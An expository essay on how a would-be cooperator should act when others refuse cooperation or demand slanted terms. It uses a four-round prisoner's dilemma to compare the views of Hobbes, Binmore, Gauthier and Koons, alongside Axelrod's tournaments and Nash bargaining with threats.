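# What a cooperative agent should do when others refuse acceptable terms

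## The problem, with one worked case

In a cooperation problem, several agents would all do better by acting together than by each pursuing its own advantage, but each has some reason not to do its part. Game theorists, economists and philosophers have studied such problems since the early 1950s, and much of their work concerns how agents that look only to their own goals can come to cooperate. A narrower question concerns a would-be cooperator, an agent that is ready to do its part in a joint plan if the others do theirs on terms it accepts. If the others refuse altogether, or will join only on terms it finds unacceptable, must it do whatever is best for itself, given what they do?

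The usual model of a cooperation problem is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), credit for discovering it usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells who may each confess or stay silent. Whatever the other does, each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, yet both get heavier sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. An ordinary swap can have the same structure. Bill owns a blue cap and would rather have a red one, Rose owns a red cap and would rather have a blue one, and each would most like to have both. If they must decide separately whether to hand over a cap, each does better by keeping it, so the swap they both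 want does not happen.

A game in this sense consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. The payoff measures how well the outcome serves that player's goals, whatever they are. Any concern an agent has for strangers is already included in its payoffs, so kinder players still face the dilemma if their payoffs rank the outcomes in the same order.

### The four-round case

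Two agents play four rounds. In each round, each agent either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

An agent's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. Within a single round the best reply is always to defect, which brings 5 instead of 3 against a partner that cooperates and 2 instead of 0 against one that defects. An agent that always chooses its best reply to what it expects of the others practises individual maximisation. Two such agents both defect, and the result is a Nash equilibrium (or simply an equilibrium), an outcome in which everyone is playing a best reply to everyone else. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no change would make one party better off without making another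 worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, since both agents could have had 3. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal here, because the only rival is for the agents to take turns exploiting each other, and that averages only 2.5 per round.

Over the four rounds, three outcomes matter.

| Plan for the four rounds | Would-be cooperator | Partner | Gain of each over no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
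| Both cooperate throughout | 12 | 12 | 4 and 4 |
| The partner defects once, the would-be cooperator never | 9 | 14 | 1 and 6 |
| Neither ever cooperates | 8 | 8 | none |

The slanted plan in the middle row has three rounds of mutual cooperation, worth 9 to each side, and one round that adds 5 to the partner's total and nothing to the other side's. The bottom row is the fallback outcome if the two sides reach no agreement, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point.

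Meeting four times is not enough to get the two agents to 12. Both know that the fourth round is the last, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. If both will defect in the fourth round whatever happens in the third, neither has a reason to cooperate in the third, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. (Some philosophers doubt this inference, because an agent that has just watched its partner cooperate twice may no longer expect it to defect.) The two better plans therefore need a way to hold each side to its word, such as a court that enforces contracts or, between computer programs, the ability to inspect each other's code. Game theorists call a game non-cooperative when its players cannot make binding agreements. The four-round case assumes that the agents can make them, so the only difficulty is choosing the terms.

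Pareto-optimality does not settle that choice. It rules out the 8 each, but 12 each is Pareto-optimal and so is 9 and 14, because any plan that gave the would-be cooperator more than 9 would give its partner less than 14. Self-interest does not rule out the slanted plan either, since 9 is better than 8. If "acceptable" meant only "better than no deal", the would-be cooperator would have to accept it, and a partner that knew this would have no reason to offer 12 and could be expected to propose 9 and 14. The partner could not demand much more, because two defections against an agent that cooperates throughout would leave that agent with 6, less than the 8 it would get by walking away.

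An agent that turns down 9 and ends up with 8 needs some other standard, and it cannot get one from the numbers alone. Equal figures do not make 12 and 12 fair, because each agent's payoffs are on its own scale. Doubling all of one agent's figures would leave its choices unchanged but turn the "equal" outcome into 24 and 12. A better reason to call the outcome fair is that the two agents occupy the same position, so swapping them would leave the game unchanged. Few real bargains have this symmetry. "Acceptable terms" here means a division of the gains from cooperation that an agent will agree to, and theories differ on what makes a division acceptable.

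### Three kinds of refusal

Agents that "won't cooperate" can be in different situations that call for different treatment. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two of them. It observes that research on multi-agent learning, in which several artificial agents learn in a shared environment, had mostly studied environments with a single cooperative outcome on which all the agents can agree. Many real situations are instead bargaining problems, with several Pareto-optimal outcomes over which the agents' preferences conflict. An agent that holds back when there is only one cooperative outcome is refusing to cooperate at all, whereas in a bargaining problem it may be willing to cooperate and object only to the division.

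A refuser will not cooperate on any terms, so in the four-round case it defects every round. A would-be cooperator that cooperated every round anyway would end with 0 and the refuser with 20, whereas if it defected every round, each would end with 8. Compared with mutual defection, each round of one-sided cooperation lowers the cooperator's payoff by 2 and raises the refuser's by 3. The only open question is whether the would-be cooperator has some reason, apart from its own payoff, to cooperate anyway. The answer may also depend on whether it can leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of the game with a third move, opting out, which gives a higher payoff than mutual defection and a lower one than mutual cooperation. The best reply to a defector is then to opt out, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

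A demander will cooperate, but only on terms that favour itself. Suppose its position is fixed and it will accept only a split of 9 for the agent and 14 for itself. The agent's best reply is to accept. Under individual maximisation, the agent should therefore withhold cooperation from the refuser but give in to the demander, so "falling back on self-interest" does not always mean standing firm against bad terms.

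A demander may sincerely believe that 12 and 12 favours the other side, perhaps because the demander brings more skill or takes more risk. Each party then sees itself as trying to cooperate and the other as making demands. This is roughly what Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement. They argued that the usual learning algorithms for inducing cooperation fail when such disagreement leaves several cooperative equilibria in competition, and they illustrated the failure empirically. Agents that can follow different norms in different circumstances have a chance of resolving these disputes. Some failures remain because of a trade-off that Stastny and colleagues regard as fundamental: an agent that accommodates more ideas of a proper division loses fewer deals that both sides wanted, but is easier to exploit.

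Then there is the partner whose intentions the would-be cooperator cannot know. In a single round this ignorance makes no difference to an individual maximiser, for whom defecting pays exactly 2 more than cooperating whatever the partner does. Over four rounds, with no binding agreement, it can matter a good deal. Suppose the partner is either a refuser or a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates if it expects the others to and otherwise does not. Suppose also that the conditional cooperator opens by cooperating and then copies whatever the other side did in the round before. A would-be cooperator that follows the same rule will get 12 from the conditional cooperator but only 6 from the refuser, to which it loses the opening round. By defecting throughout it would get 11 and 8. Following the rule is the better gamble only if the chance of having met a conditional cooperator is above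 two in three. (A less scrupulous agent, which meant to betray its copying partner in the last round and collect 14, would take the gamble at anything above two in five.)

### Hobbes's conditional rule and four positions

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes made the duty to cooperate depend on the prospects of peace. He considered people who live with no common power to keep them in awe. He called their condition war, meaning any period in which people are known to be ready to fight, whether or not they are fighting. The general rule of reason, he held, is for each of them to seek peace "as far as he has hope of obtaining it", and otherwise to use "all helps and advantages of war".

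Hobbes gave the two halves of this rule different standing. Seeking peace is the first law of nature and is binding, while defending oneself by all available means is a right of nature, which a person is free to use or not. On this reading, a would-be cooperator that meets a refuser may play its best reply, but the rule does not oblige it to. When survival is at stake, the permission becomes a duty, because Hobbes also defined a law of nature as a rule that forbids a man to omit what he thinks will best preserve his life. Survival does not depend on the difference between 8 and 0 in a game, though it might be at stake in the situations the game represents.

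Under Hobbes's second law of nature, a person should be willing, "when others are so too", to give up the right to do as he likes, and should be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. If the others will not give up theirs, he has no reason to go first, for that would be "to expose himself to prey". The equal-liberty clause applies to the demander, which reserves one defection for itself and allows the other side none. So Hobbes did have a symmetrical standard for what terms a person should offer and be content with. It is less clear whether a person should accept worse terms when the alternative is war. Since Hobbes also held that every voluntary act aims at some good to the person who does it, he might well have thought a gain of one point was enough.

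Hobbes was bleaker about unknown intentions. He listed "diffidence", meaning distrust, among the three causes of quarrel, and he thought the most reasonable precaution for people who distrust one another is to strike first. He thought this was true even of people who would be content with modest bounds, because they cannot count on others to be. Two would-be cooperators can therefore end up with 8 each, although neither is a refuser or a demander. Promises help little, since "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word", and their force comes from fear of the consequences of breaking them. Hobbes's rule depends on hope, but he gave no figure for how much hope is enough. In the gamble above the figure was two in three, but it would differ with other payoffs.

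David Gauthier is the modern philosopher who took up this line of thought most fully. In *A Society of Individuals*, Gauthier (2016) wrote that the basic problem of interaction is that maximising one's own utility is sometimes incompatible with reaching a Pareto-optimal outcome. He said the orthodox side with maximisation, and late in his career he broke with them and sided with Pareto-optimality. Hurley's review of *Rational Deliberation*, a 2022 collection of Gauthier's essays, traces his move from defending maximisation to holding that an interaction cannot be fully rational if some people could have benefited more without making others worse off. By Hurley's account, Gauthier also wanted the outcome to be relatively fair, which counts against 9 and 14.

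In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), Gauthier requires rational agents to cooperate in realising an agreed outcome rather than seek their best reply to one another. People who have agreed on nothing have no such outcome to realise, so the requirement seems to leave them only the option of responding to what each expects of the others. That is close to where Hobbes's rule leaves people who have no hope of peace, even though Gauthier meant his theory to replace best-reply reasoning.

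Theorists disagree about whether the would-be cooperator should fall back on its own best reply, and about why. On the orthodox view in game theory it must, because rational choice consists only in choosing a best reply to what one expects of others. Contractarians such as Gauthier, who ground morality in terms that rational people would agree to, hold that one should cooperate with those who are willing on fair terms and maximise one's own payoff only against the rest. Theorists of group reasoning start from the combination of actions that would be best for the players collectively, an idea that Sugden applies to Gauthier's work in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. Some of these theorists conclude that an agent should still do its part in the joint plan when others fall short. Another position, from bargaining theory, is that one should hold out for fair terms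 and turn down the 9, even though that leaves only 8, so that nobody profits from making unfair demands.

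## The view that falling back on one's own best reply is forced

Hobbes allowed a would-be cooperator to look after itself when others would not make peace. Orthodox game theory is stricter, because it treats choosing anything less than one's best reply as a mistake. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, asked what a game theorist can do in the prisoner's dilemma, or any other game, except look for the best reply to the other players' strategies. He counts himself a follower of Hobbes but does not assume that people are selfish. His argument depends on what a game's payoffs mean.

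### What the payoffs already contain

On this account, economists learn an agent's preferences from the choices it makes when nobody else is acting. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent would defect knowing for certain that its partner had cooperated, its payoff for defecting must be larger than its payoff for cooperating in that case, as 5 is larger than 3. If it would also defect knowing that its partner had defected, its payoff for defecting must be larger there too, as 2 is larger than 0. An agent that would defect in both cases does not need to know what its partner will do, so it is rational for it to defect. Sympathy gives it no further reason to cooperate, because an agent moved by sympathy would have chosen differently and would have had different payoffs.

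Critics complain that this reduces the analysis to a tautology with no bearing on anything real. Binmore replied that nobody makes that complaint about 2 + 2 = 4. He saw no paradox in two rational agents getting 2 each when they could have had 3 each, since the game leaves out the conditions under which rational agents cooperate. He compared them to strong swimmers who drown when thrown into a lake with their feet in concrete. He also rejected Kant's idea that each player should choose what would be best if everybody chose it, as an example of what psychologists call magical reasoning.

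Sugden also takes payoffs from one-person decisions, but denies that they settle how an agent should act when another rational agent is deciding too. Payoffs represent only what an agent prefers when it decides alone. A theory of rational play may in principle give any answer about how to act with others, as long as its author can justify it. Gauthier's claim that rational players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore not contradictory, although it may still be false.

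In *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Lehtinen (2011) recommends defection because it gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, but he agrees with Sugden that this is not a matter of definition. Neither player knows what the other has chosen, so Binmore's two questions concern situations that the players are not in. Lehtinen adds that an analyst who may appeal to such hypothetical choices must also consider a choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, in which the players would choose mutual cooperation.

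Lehtinen seems right about this. The case for defection rests on the principle that an agent should take whichever action does better in every case. That principle is very hard to reject when the partner's choice doesn't depend at all on one's own, but it is still a principle that opponents of the orthodox view are entitled to dispute.

### Two instructions in the four-round case

Under the orthodox rule, the would-be cooperator defects against a refuser (getting 8 rather than 0) but gives in to a demander committed to 9 for the cooperator and 14 for itself (getting 9 rather than 8). Giving in is the best reply because the demander committed first. The demander also gets 8 if it walks away, so it would rather settle for 12 than have no agreement. If the would-be cooperator had first committed to accepting nothing below 12, the demander's best reply would have been to give in. Both 12 each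 and the demander's terms are equilibria of the bargaining. The best-reply rule determines only who must give way once the other side has committed, so it does not select between these equilibria.

The same thing happens in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of some money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder that wanted only money would accept any positive offer. Binmore rejects the common criticism that the orthodox view predicts this outcome. He and his colleagues found that evolutionary processes, in which players drift towards strategies that have earned more, can easily settle on a different equilibrium, where the responder would reject some low offers.

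### Repeated play and the patience it needs

Unless something binds the agents, cooperation unravels in the four-round case because they know which round is the last. If they never know this, the threat of future retaliation can keep them cooperating. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, works through several strategies that make such threats. Under the harshest, grim trigger, an agent cooperates in the first round and continues to do so as long as both sides have always cooperated. After a single defection by either side, it defects forever.

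Let δ be the weight of the next round relative to the present one, a number between 0 and 1. It may be below 1 because the agent is impatient or because the game may stop. With the payoffs of the four-round case, cooperating for ever with a partner that plays grim trigger is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth

5 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 5 + 2δ / (1 − δ).

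Multiplying both sums by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ, or δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 2) = 2/3. The next round must count for at least two thirds as much as this one. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperation can therefore survive in a game that lasts three rounds on average, even though it unravels in a game of exactly four.

The threat must also be one that the agent would carry out. Grim trigger meets this condition because defecting is the best reply to a partner that will defect forever. Slantchev points out that this holds only if each agent reacts to its own defections as well as its partner's. Otherwise, an agent that had just defected would have to keep cooperating while its partner punished it, and it would do better to defect.

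Permanent defection is a heavy penalty for one lapse, and shorter punishments can work. With these payoffs, they must last at least three rounds, because a defection gains 2 immediately and each later round of punishment takes away only 1. Three rounds are enough if δ is about 0.81 or more.

A long future also reduces the hope that Hobbes's rule requires. Suppose the partner is either a refuser or an agent that plays grim trigger. By opening with cooperation, an agent loses 2 in either case, compared with defecting throughout. If the partner plays grim trigger, the agent then gains 1 in every later round. At δ = 0.9 those later gains are worth 9, so the gamble is worthwhile if the chance of a grim-trigger partner is above two in nine. In the four-round gamble described earlier, the chance had to be above two in three.

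### The folk theorem and the slanted deal

The threat of permanent defection can enforce many plans besides constant cooperation. Several game theorists independently worked out which ones in the early 1950s, so their result is known as the folk theorem. As Binmore states it, any outcome of the single game can be an equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated game if it gives each player at least its minimax payoff, which is the most a player can get when the others do their worst to it. The players must be patient, expect to go on meeting and be able to monitor one another easily. In the four-round case the minimax payoff is 2 a round, since the worst a partner can do is defect.

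The slanted deal passes this test. Repeated indefinitely, it gives the would-be cooperator an average of 2.25 a round and its partner 3.5. The would-be cooperator is most tempted to break the deal in the round just before its partner is due to defect, when it could take 5 instead of 3 and avoid the coming 0. To resist, it needs a δ of about 0.93, compared with 2/3 for the even plan. Slanted terms are harder to enforce because the side that gets less has less to lose, but sufficiently patient agents can enforce them. The lecture notes *Repeated games (2005)* give the general result that, in the prisoner's dilemma, any feasible pair of averages above the mutual-defection payoffs can be an equilibrium, supported by threats the players would carry out, if they discount the future little enough.

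Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, so a refuser may be a rational agent that expects others to defect. Talk may not change its mind. Binmore illustrates this with the stag hunt, a game in which each player's best reply is to do what the other does. Suppose Adam tells Eve that he will cooperate. If he means it, her cooperation raises his payoff from 0 to 4, and if he is lying, it raises his payoff from 2 to 3. He would make the promise in either case, so Eve can't learn from it whether he will cooperate.

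Repetition thus explains how maximisers can cooperate but does not fix the terms. Binmore calls this the equilibrium selection problem. Considering only Pareto-optimal equilibria does not solve it, because there are usually many of those too. He proposes that fairness evolved to select one, and compares it to the rule of the road, where agreeing on a side matters more than which side it is. A would-be cooperator that turned down 9 could then be following a local convention without departing from self-interest. But where the convention was 9 and 14, patient agents could keep to that instead. Binmore insists that working norms of fairness help to balance power and do not replace it.

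### Axelrod's tournaments

The folk theorem allows so many equilibria that an agent cannot use it to work out how to play against a stranger. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a competition to find out. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes the rules. Axelrod invited scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The payoffs were the same as in the four-round case, except that mutual defection was worth 1 point instead of 2. The program with the most points won.

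The winner was tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, which follows the rule described earlier of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. It averaged 504 points a match, where two programs that always cooperate get 600 each. For the second tournament, Axelrod gave the entrants a detailed analysis of the first and no longer told them how long a match would be. Tit-for-tat won again, in a field of 63. Axelrod attributed its success to being nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and clear enough for others to understand. It won by doing well with many different partners, though it could never outscore its partner in a single match because it defects only after its partner has.

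Tit-for-tat's success also depended on who else had entered. The top eight programs in the first tournament were all nice and cooperated almost perfectly with one another, so two programs that were not nice largely decided the order among them. Against one of these two, tit-for-tat scored 597, while the other seven nice programs scored between 307 and 433. Rapoport and colleagues used the original scores to rerun the contest as three groups of five programs, followed by a final between the group winners. Across all possible groupings, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time and another nice program won 30%. They also noted that tit-for-tat would have come last if programs had been ranked by matches won. This objection matters less here, because a would-be cooperator wants a high payoff and gains nothing by beating its partner.

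Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code of the 63 programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times for *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The programs cooperated in 75% of their moves, probably because many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the earlier tournament and wrote programs to cooperate with it.

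Tit-for-tat does worse when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another mistake either restores cooperation or locks them into mutual defection. When Knight and colleagues made 1% of moves go wrong, tit-for-tat fell behind Borufsen's program, which came only tenth. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of a run of alternating defections. It also checks every 25 rounds how often its partner has cooperated, and starts defecting if the partner rarely cooperates or seems to move at random.

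Tit-for-tat also did badly against a wider field of opponents. Knight and colleagues entered the original programs in a tournament of 272 strategies, with no mistaken moves, and strategies trained by machine learning took most of the top places. The leaders cooperated with one another and exploited weaker partners. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, in which tit-for-tat never won. Retaliating against defection and then returning to cooperation still looks like sound advice for repeated play, but how quickly to forgive depends on the other players and on how often moves go wrong. The tournaments offer less guidance on demanders, because the programs could not propose terms or commit themselves to any.

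### What happens without an agreement

In the four-round case, the fallback outcome of 8 each is undisputed because defecting is each agent's best reply, secures the highest payoff either can guarantee itself, and is the most damaging threat either can make. In other games, different actions can meet these three criteria, and theorists disagree about which criterion defines the fallback.

Suppose the partner has a third move, an attack, which gives the would-be cooperator −3 and the partner 1 whatever the would-be cooperator does. Attacking is never the partner's best reply, since defecting gives it 2 or 5. But the attack might affect the terms under the best-known rule for dividing gains, which comes from the mathematician John Nash. Under this rule, the two sides choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over the fallback.

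| Definition of the fallback | Would-be cooperator | Partner | Deal with the largest product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each plays its best reply to the other | 8 | 8 | 12 and 12 |
| Each gets the most it can guarantee itself | −12 | 8 | 3 and 18 |
| Each carries out its most effective threat | −12 | 4 | 6 and 16 |

The attack makes no difference when the fallback is mutual best replies. But if the fallback is what each side can guarantee itself, the would-be cooperator does very badly, because it cannot prevent an attack. No moves by the two agents would produce the guaranteed payoffs of −12 and 8 together, so they are an odd account of what happens when talks fail. They do fit the folk theorem, which uses guaranteed payoffs to set the limits of what repeated play can sustain. In repeated play, a partner able to attack could hold the would-be cooperator to a plan worth less than 2 a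 round.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to include threats. Each side first chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, with the aim of getting better terms. In this example the partner does best to threaten the attack. If it carried out the attack for four rounds, it would lose 4 points compared with mutual defection, but the would-be cooperator would lose 20. The resulting deal gives the would-be cooperator 6 points, less than the 8 it would get if both sides played their best replies without negotiating. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of compromise between agents that cannot communicate, also shows that bargains based on Nash's threats can be worse than an equilibrium.

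A partner that maximises its own payoff would not carry out a threat of this kind, because once the talks have failed, an attack brings it 1 a round when it could have 2. A would-be cooperator that knew this could ignore the threat, so Nash's approach needs something that binds the agents to their threats. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the bargaining as a series of alternating offers, with and without such commitment. Their results differed from the standard ones, which they could recover only by adding further assumptions. According to Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, the difficulty is much smaller if the agents meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. Others prefer to weaken the role of threats. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining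 Solutions??*, proposes "kinder" fallback points for this purpose but regards the problem as open.

### The cost of being a known maximiser

The main weakness of the orthodox view, as the four-round case showed, is that others can exploit an agent they can rely on to maximise. A partner that knows it faces a maximiser, and can commit itself first, will demand 14 for itself and leave the maximiser 9. An agent known to turn down anything below 12 would have got 12, so the maximiser loses 3 points by its own measure. Extortion strategies do something similar in repeated play by holding an adaptable partner to a small share of the gains.

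The orthodox reply is that an agent can treat its reputation as one more thing to maximise. Turning down 9 loses the agent 1 point now, but it gains 3 if the refusal leads a later partner to offer the even plan instead of the slanted one. Ignoring any discount for delay, refusing is worthwhile if the chance of changing even one later offer is above one in three. Economists have built formal models on this idea. *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* describes models in which players may be committed to a bargaining posture from the start, and each tries to convince the other that its posture is tough.

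Reputation may also sustain some cooperation in games with a known end. *Returns-Based Beliefs and The Prisoner's Dilemma* names reputation building and altruism as the leading theoretical explanations of cooperation in such games. If a partner thinks it may be facing a genuine tit-for-tat player, a maximiser can do well by playing tit-for-tat until near the end.

This reply works only when others learn of the refusal and there are more bargains to come. A demander also has a reputation to protect, and if both agents hold out for the sake of later bargains, they will get 8 each. Binmore also thinks an agent can't count on others to recognise that it is disposed to refuse bad terms. He calls the belief that people can reliably read one another's dispositions the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, and he points to the many successful deceptions that newspapers report. The orthodox instruction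 is still to take the 9 when there is only one bargain, nobody else observes it, and the demander cannot change its position.

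## The view that one should cooperate with the willing and maximise against the rest

A demander can limit a known maximiser to 9, and two maximisers that know when their dealings will end get only 8 each. Gauthier thought results like these required a different account of rational choice. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he proposed constrained maximisation. A constrained maximiser does its part in a fair joint plan when it expects its partners to do theirs, even if breaking the plan would give it more. It plays its best reply against everyone else.

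In the four-round case, two constrained maximisers that recognise each other get 12 each without a court to enforce the plan. An individual maximiser would defect in the last round and finish with 14. A constrained maximiser cooperates in that round too. Since neither side expects a betrayal at the end, cooperation does not break down in the earlier rounds.

In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) distinguished two kinds of choice, which helps to explain why his agent treats partners and others differently. In parametric choice, the agent takes its surroundings as fixed. For example, Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, and Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, so she only has to judge how likely his father is to need him. In strategic choice, Brian is deciding too, and he wants to go only if Jane does, so each has to guess what the other will choose.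 Gauthier accepted maximisation for parametric choice but argued that it fails in strategic choice, where a rational agent would act on a moral principle if it expected others to do the same. A refuser defects whatever the other agent is like, so an agent that meets one is in something like the parametric case and can maximise.

On Sugden's account, Gauthier's agents have two modes of reasoning. The default is the natural mode, that of a state of nature, in which each agent plays its best reply. Agents turn to the cooperative mode, roughly speaking, when natural reasoning would lead to an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. (Sugden reads the cooperative mode as a form of group reasoning.)

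### Which plans and which partners

In Gauthier's account, a constrained maximiser joins a plan only if the plan is close to fair and Pareto-optimal, and only if it expects to get more by joining than it would if everyone maximised individually, after allowing for the chance that others will not do their part. Suppose the partner in a single round cooperates with probability x. Cooperating is worth 3x on average and mutual defection is worth 2, so a constrained maximiser cooperates when x is above two thirds. An individual maximiser defects whatever the value of x.

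Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, describes Gauthier's standard of fairness, by which the fair plan is the one that makes the smallest relative benefit as large as possible. An agent's relative benefit is its gain over its fallback, divided by the largest gain it could have had while the other side still got at least its own fallback. In the four-round case, the largest gain is 6 for each agent, since neither can get more than 14 without leaving the other below its fallback of 8. The even plan gives each agent a gain of 4, or two thirds of the largest gain. The slanted plan gives one agent the full 6 and the other only 1, or one sixth, so the even plan is the fair one. Doubling all of one agent's payoffs would not change this, because the fractions would stay the same.

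The willing partners in this theory are conditional cooperators. *Preference's Progress* (MacIntosh 1991) describes Gauthier's agent as cooperating only where its partner would otherwise probably defect, and as free to defect everywhere else. On that reading, an agent that would cooperate with anybody does not qualify as a partner. This is awkward for a theory meant to show that morality is rational, because a constrained maximiser would defect against such an agent in all four rounds, taking 20 and leaving it with nothing.

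### How well agents must read one another

Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent" rather than perfectly readable. Koons explains this to mean that they have a reasonably good chance of telling how another person makes decisions. An agent is then more likely to pass for a constrained maximiser if it is one. Passing for one brings more chances to cooperate, and those chances are valuable, so the disposition can leave the agent better off overall.

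Whether it does depends on how often agents misread one another. Let p be the chance that two cooperators (here, constrained maximisers) recognise each other, and q the chance that a cooperator mistakes an individual maximiser for another cooperator. Let r be the share of cooperators among the agents a cooperator meets. If two cooperators fail to recognise each other, both defect.

Mutual defection brings 2 in a single round. A cooperator gets 1 more than that when it and another cooperator recognise each other, and 2 less when a maximiser fools it. Its average payoff is therefore

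2 + rp − 2(1 − r)q.

An individual maximiser gets 3 more than mutual defection when it fools a cooperator, so it averages

2 + 3rq.

The cooperator does better when rp is greater than 3rq + 2(1 − r)q. Dividing both sides by rq gives

p/q > 3 + 2(1 − r)/r.

| Share of cooperators | p must be more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 times q |
| 50% | 5 times q |
| 10% | 21 times q |
| 1% | 201 times q |

Even in a population made up almost entirely of cooperators, p must be more than three times q, because fooling a cooperator gains a maximiser three times what recognition gains a cooperator. Where cooperators are few, this requirement is very hard to meet. Suppose cooperators recognise each other nine times in ten and mistake a maximiser for a cooperator one time in ten. Their disposition then benefits them only if they make up more than a quarter of the agents they meet. Below that share they do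 worse than the maximisers around them, so each has a reason to give up the disposition, and each one who does so leaves fewer cooperators for the rest to meet.

A would-be cooperator surrounded by refusers may therefore have no self-interested reason to become a constrained maximiser. It can improve its position by seeking out cooperators, since r is their share among the agents it meets. It can also apply stricter standards before it cooperates. If these cut p from 0.9 to 0.6 and q from 0.1 to 0.02, the disposition benefits the agent even when only 7% of its encounters are with cooperators, although it now misses a third of the good deals it used to make. Machine agents that can read each other's code might bring q close to zero. Among people, Binmore's warning about successful deceivers applies to q. If maximisers could imitate cooperators perfectly, p and q would be equal and the disposition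 would never benefit the agent.

### Refusing slanted terms

Recognising a trustworthy partner isn't enough if the partner is a demander, which keeps its agreements but insists on terms that give it 14 and the other side 9. Gauthier called agents broadly compliant if they will join any plan that leaves them better off than no cooperation, so a broad complier accepts the 9. Narrowly compliant agents join only if the plan gives them at least a fair share, or close to it, so a narrow complier refuses and both sides end with 8.

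Gauthier favoured narrow compliance, so his agent departs from best-reply reasoning in two ways. It keeps a fair agreement even though breaking it would bring 14 instead of 12, and it rejects an unfair one even though accepting would bring 9 instead of 8. "Maximise against the rest" describes how the agent plays when there is no agreement, so it does not require the agent to accept whatever agreement is on offer.

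His argument, as Koons reconstructs it, begins by supposing that broad compliance is rational. Other agents would then do well to hold out for most of the gains, and broad compliers would get very little from every deal. In a society of narrow compliers, nobody could gain by being greedy, and everyone would get a fair share. The argument relies on demanders, unlike refusers, being responsive to what others will accept, since a demander asks for 14 because it expects somebody to agree.

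Koons endorses Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman's objection that one agent's choice hardly affects how many demanders there are. To see the difficulty in the running payoffs, suppose the agents of a large population meet in random pairs to play the four-round case with enforceable agreements. Let d be the share of demanders and b the share of broad compliers. Two demanders cannot agree, so they get 8 each.

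| Type of agent | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Narrow complier | 12 − 4d |
| Broad complier | 12 − 3d |
| Demander | 8 + 6b |

A broad complier never averages less than a narrow one, and it averages more whenever there are any demanders. In a population of broad compliers, the first demander would average 14 while the others got 12, so demanding would spread. It would stop spreading when demanders made up two thirds of the population and everyone averaged 10. A single narrow complier in that population would average about 9.3, and its refusals would be too rare to change anyone's demands.

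If a population had no demanders and more than a third of its members were narrow compliers, however, no one would gain by being greedy. Everyone would get 12, including the broad compliers, who would be protected without being ready to turn down a deal themselves. Koons calls them free riders and argues that the choice between narrow and broad compliance is itself a prisoner's dilemma, in which broad compliance counts as defection.

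He illustrates the point with a three-player game in which each player chooses to be narrow, broad or unjust (a demander). If all three are narrow, they get 5 each. A player that switches to broad still gets 5, and gains if another player turns unjust. The slightest doubt about the others is therefore enough to undermine the arrangement.

To fix this, Koons proposes a stricter disposition, which he calls recursively narrow compliance. An agent with this disposition insists on at least a fair share and refuses to deal with anyone who lacks the same disposition. In the three-player game, a player that switches from narrow to broad compliance now loses both its partners, and its payoff drops from 5 to 0. Koons argues that weaker versions do not last. The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed excluding broad compliers while still dealing with agents that do not exclude broad compliers, but those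 agents would then free-ride in turn. Such a society could slide back in stages to broad compliance and then to injustice.

The stricter disposition can sustain itself once enough agents have it. Suppose strict agents replace some of the population of one third broad compliers and two thirds demanders, leaving the ratio of compliers to demanders unchanged. The strict agents do better than the others once they make up more than a third of the whole. Below that share, each strict agent does worse for being strict.

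Unlike Gauthier's narrow compliers, strict agents also turn away partners that would have given them 12, because of how those partners deal with third parties. A strict agent needs to know a good deal about potential partners, since it must judge whom they would refuse as well as how they would treat it. Koons counts infinitely many such dispositions, one for each conception of fairness, and treats the choice among them as a coordination problem. Two groups of strict agents with different ideas of a fair share would shun each other, even if every member of both was ready to cooperate.

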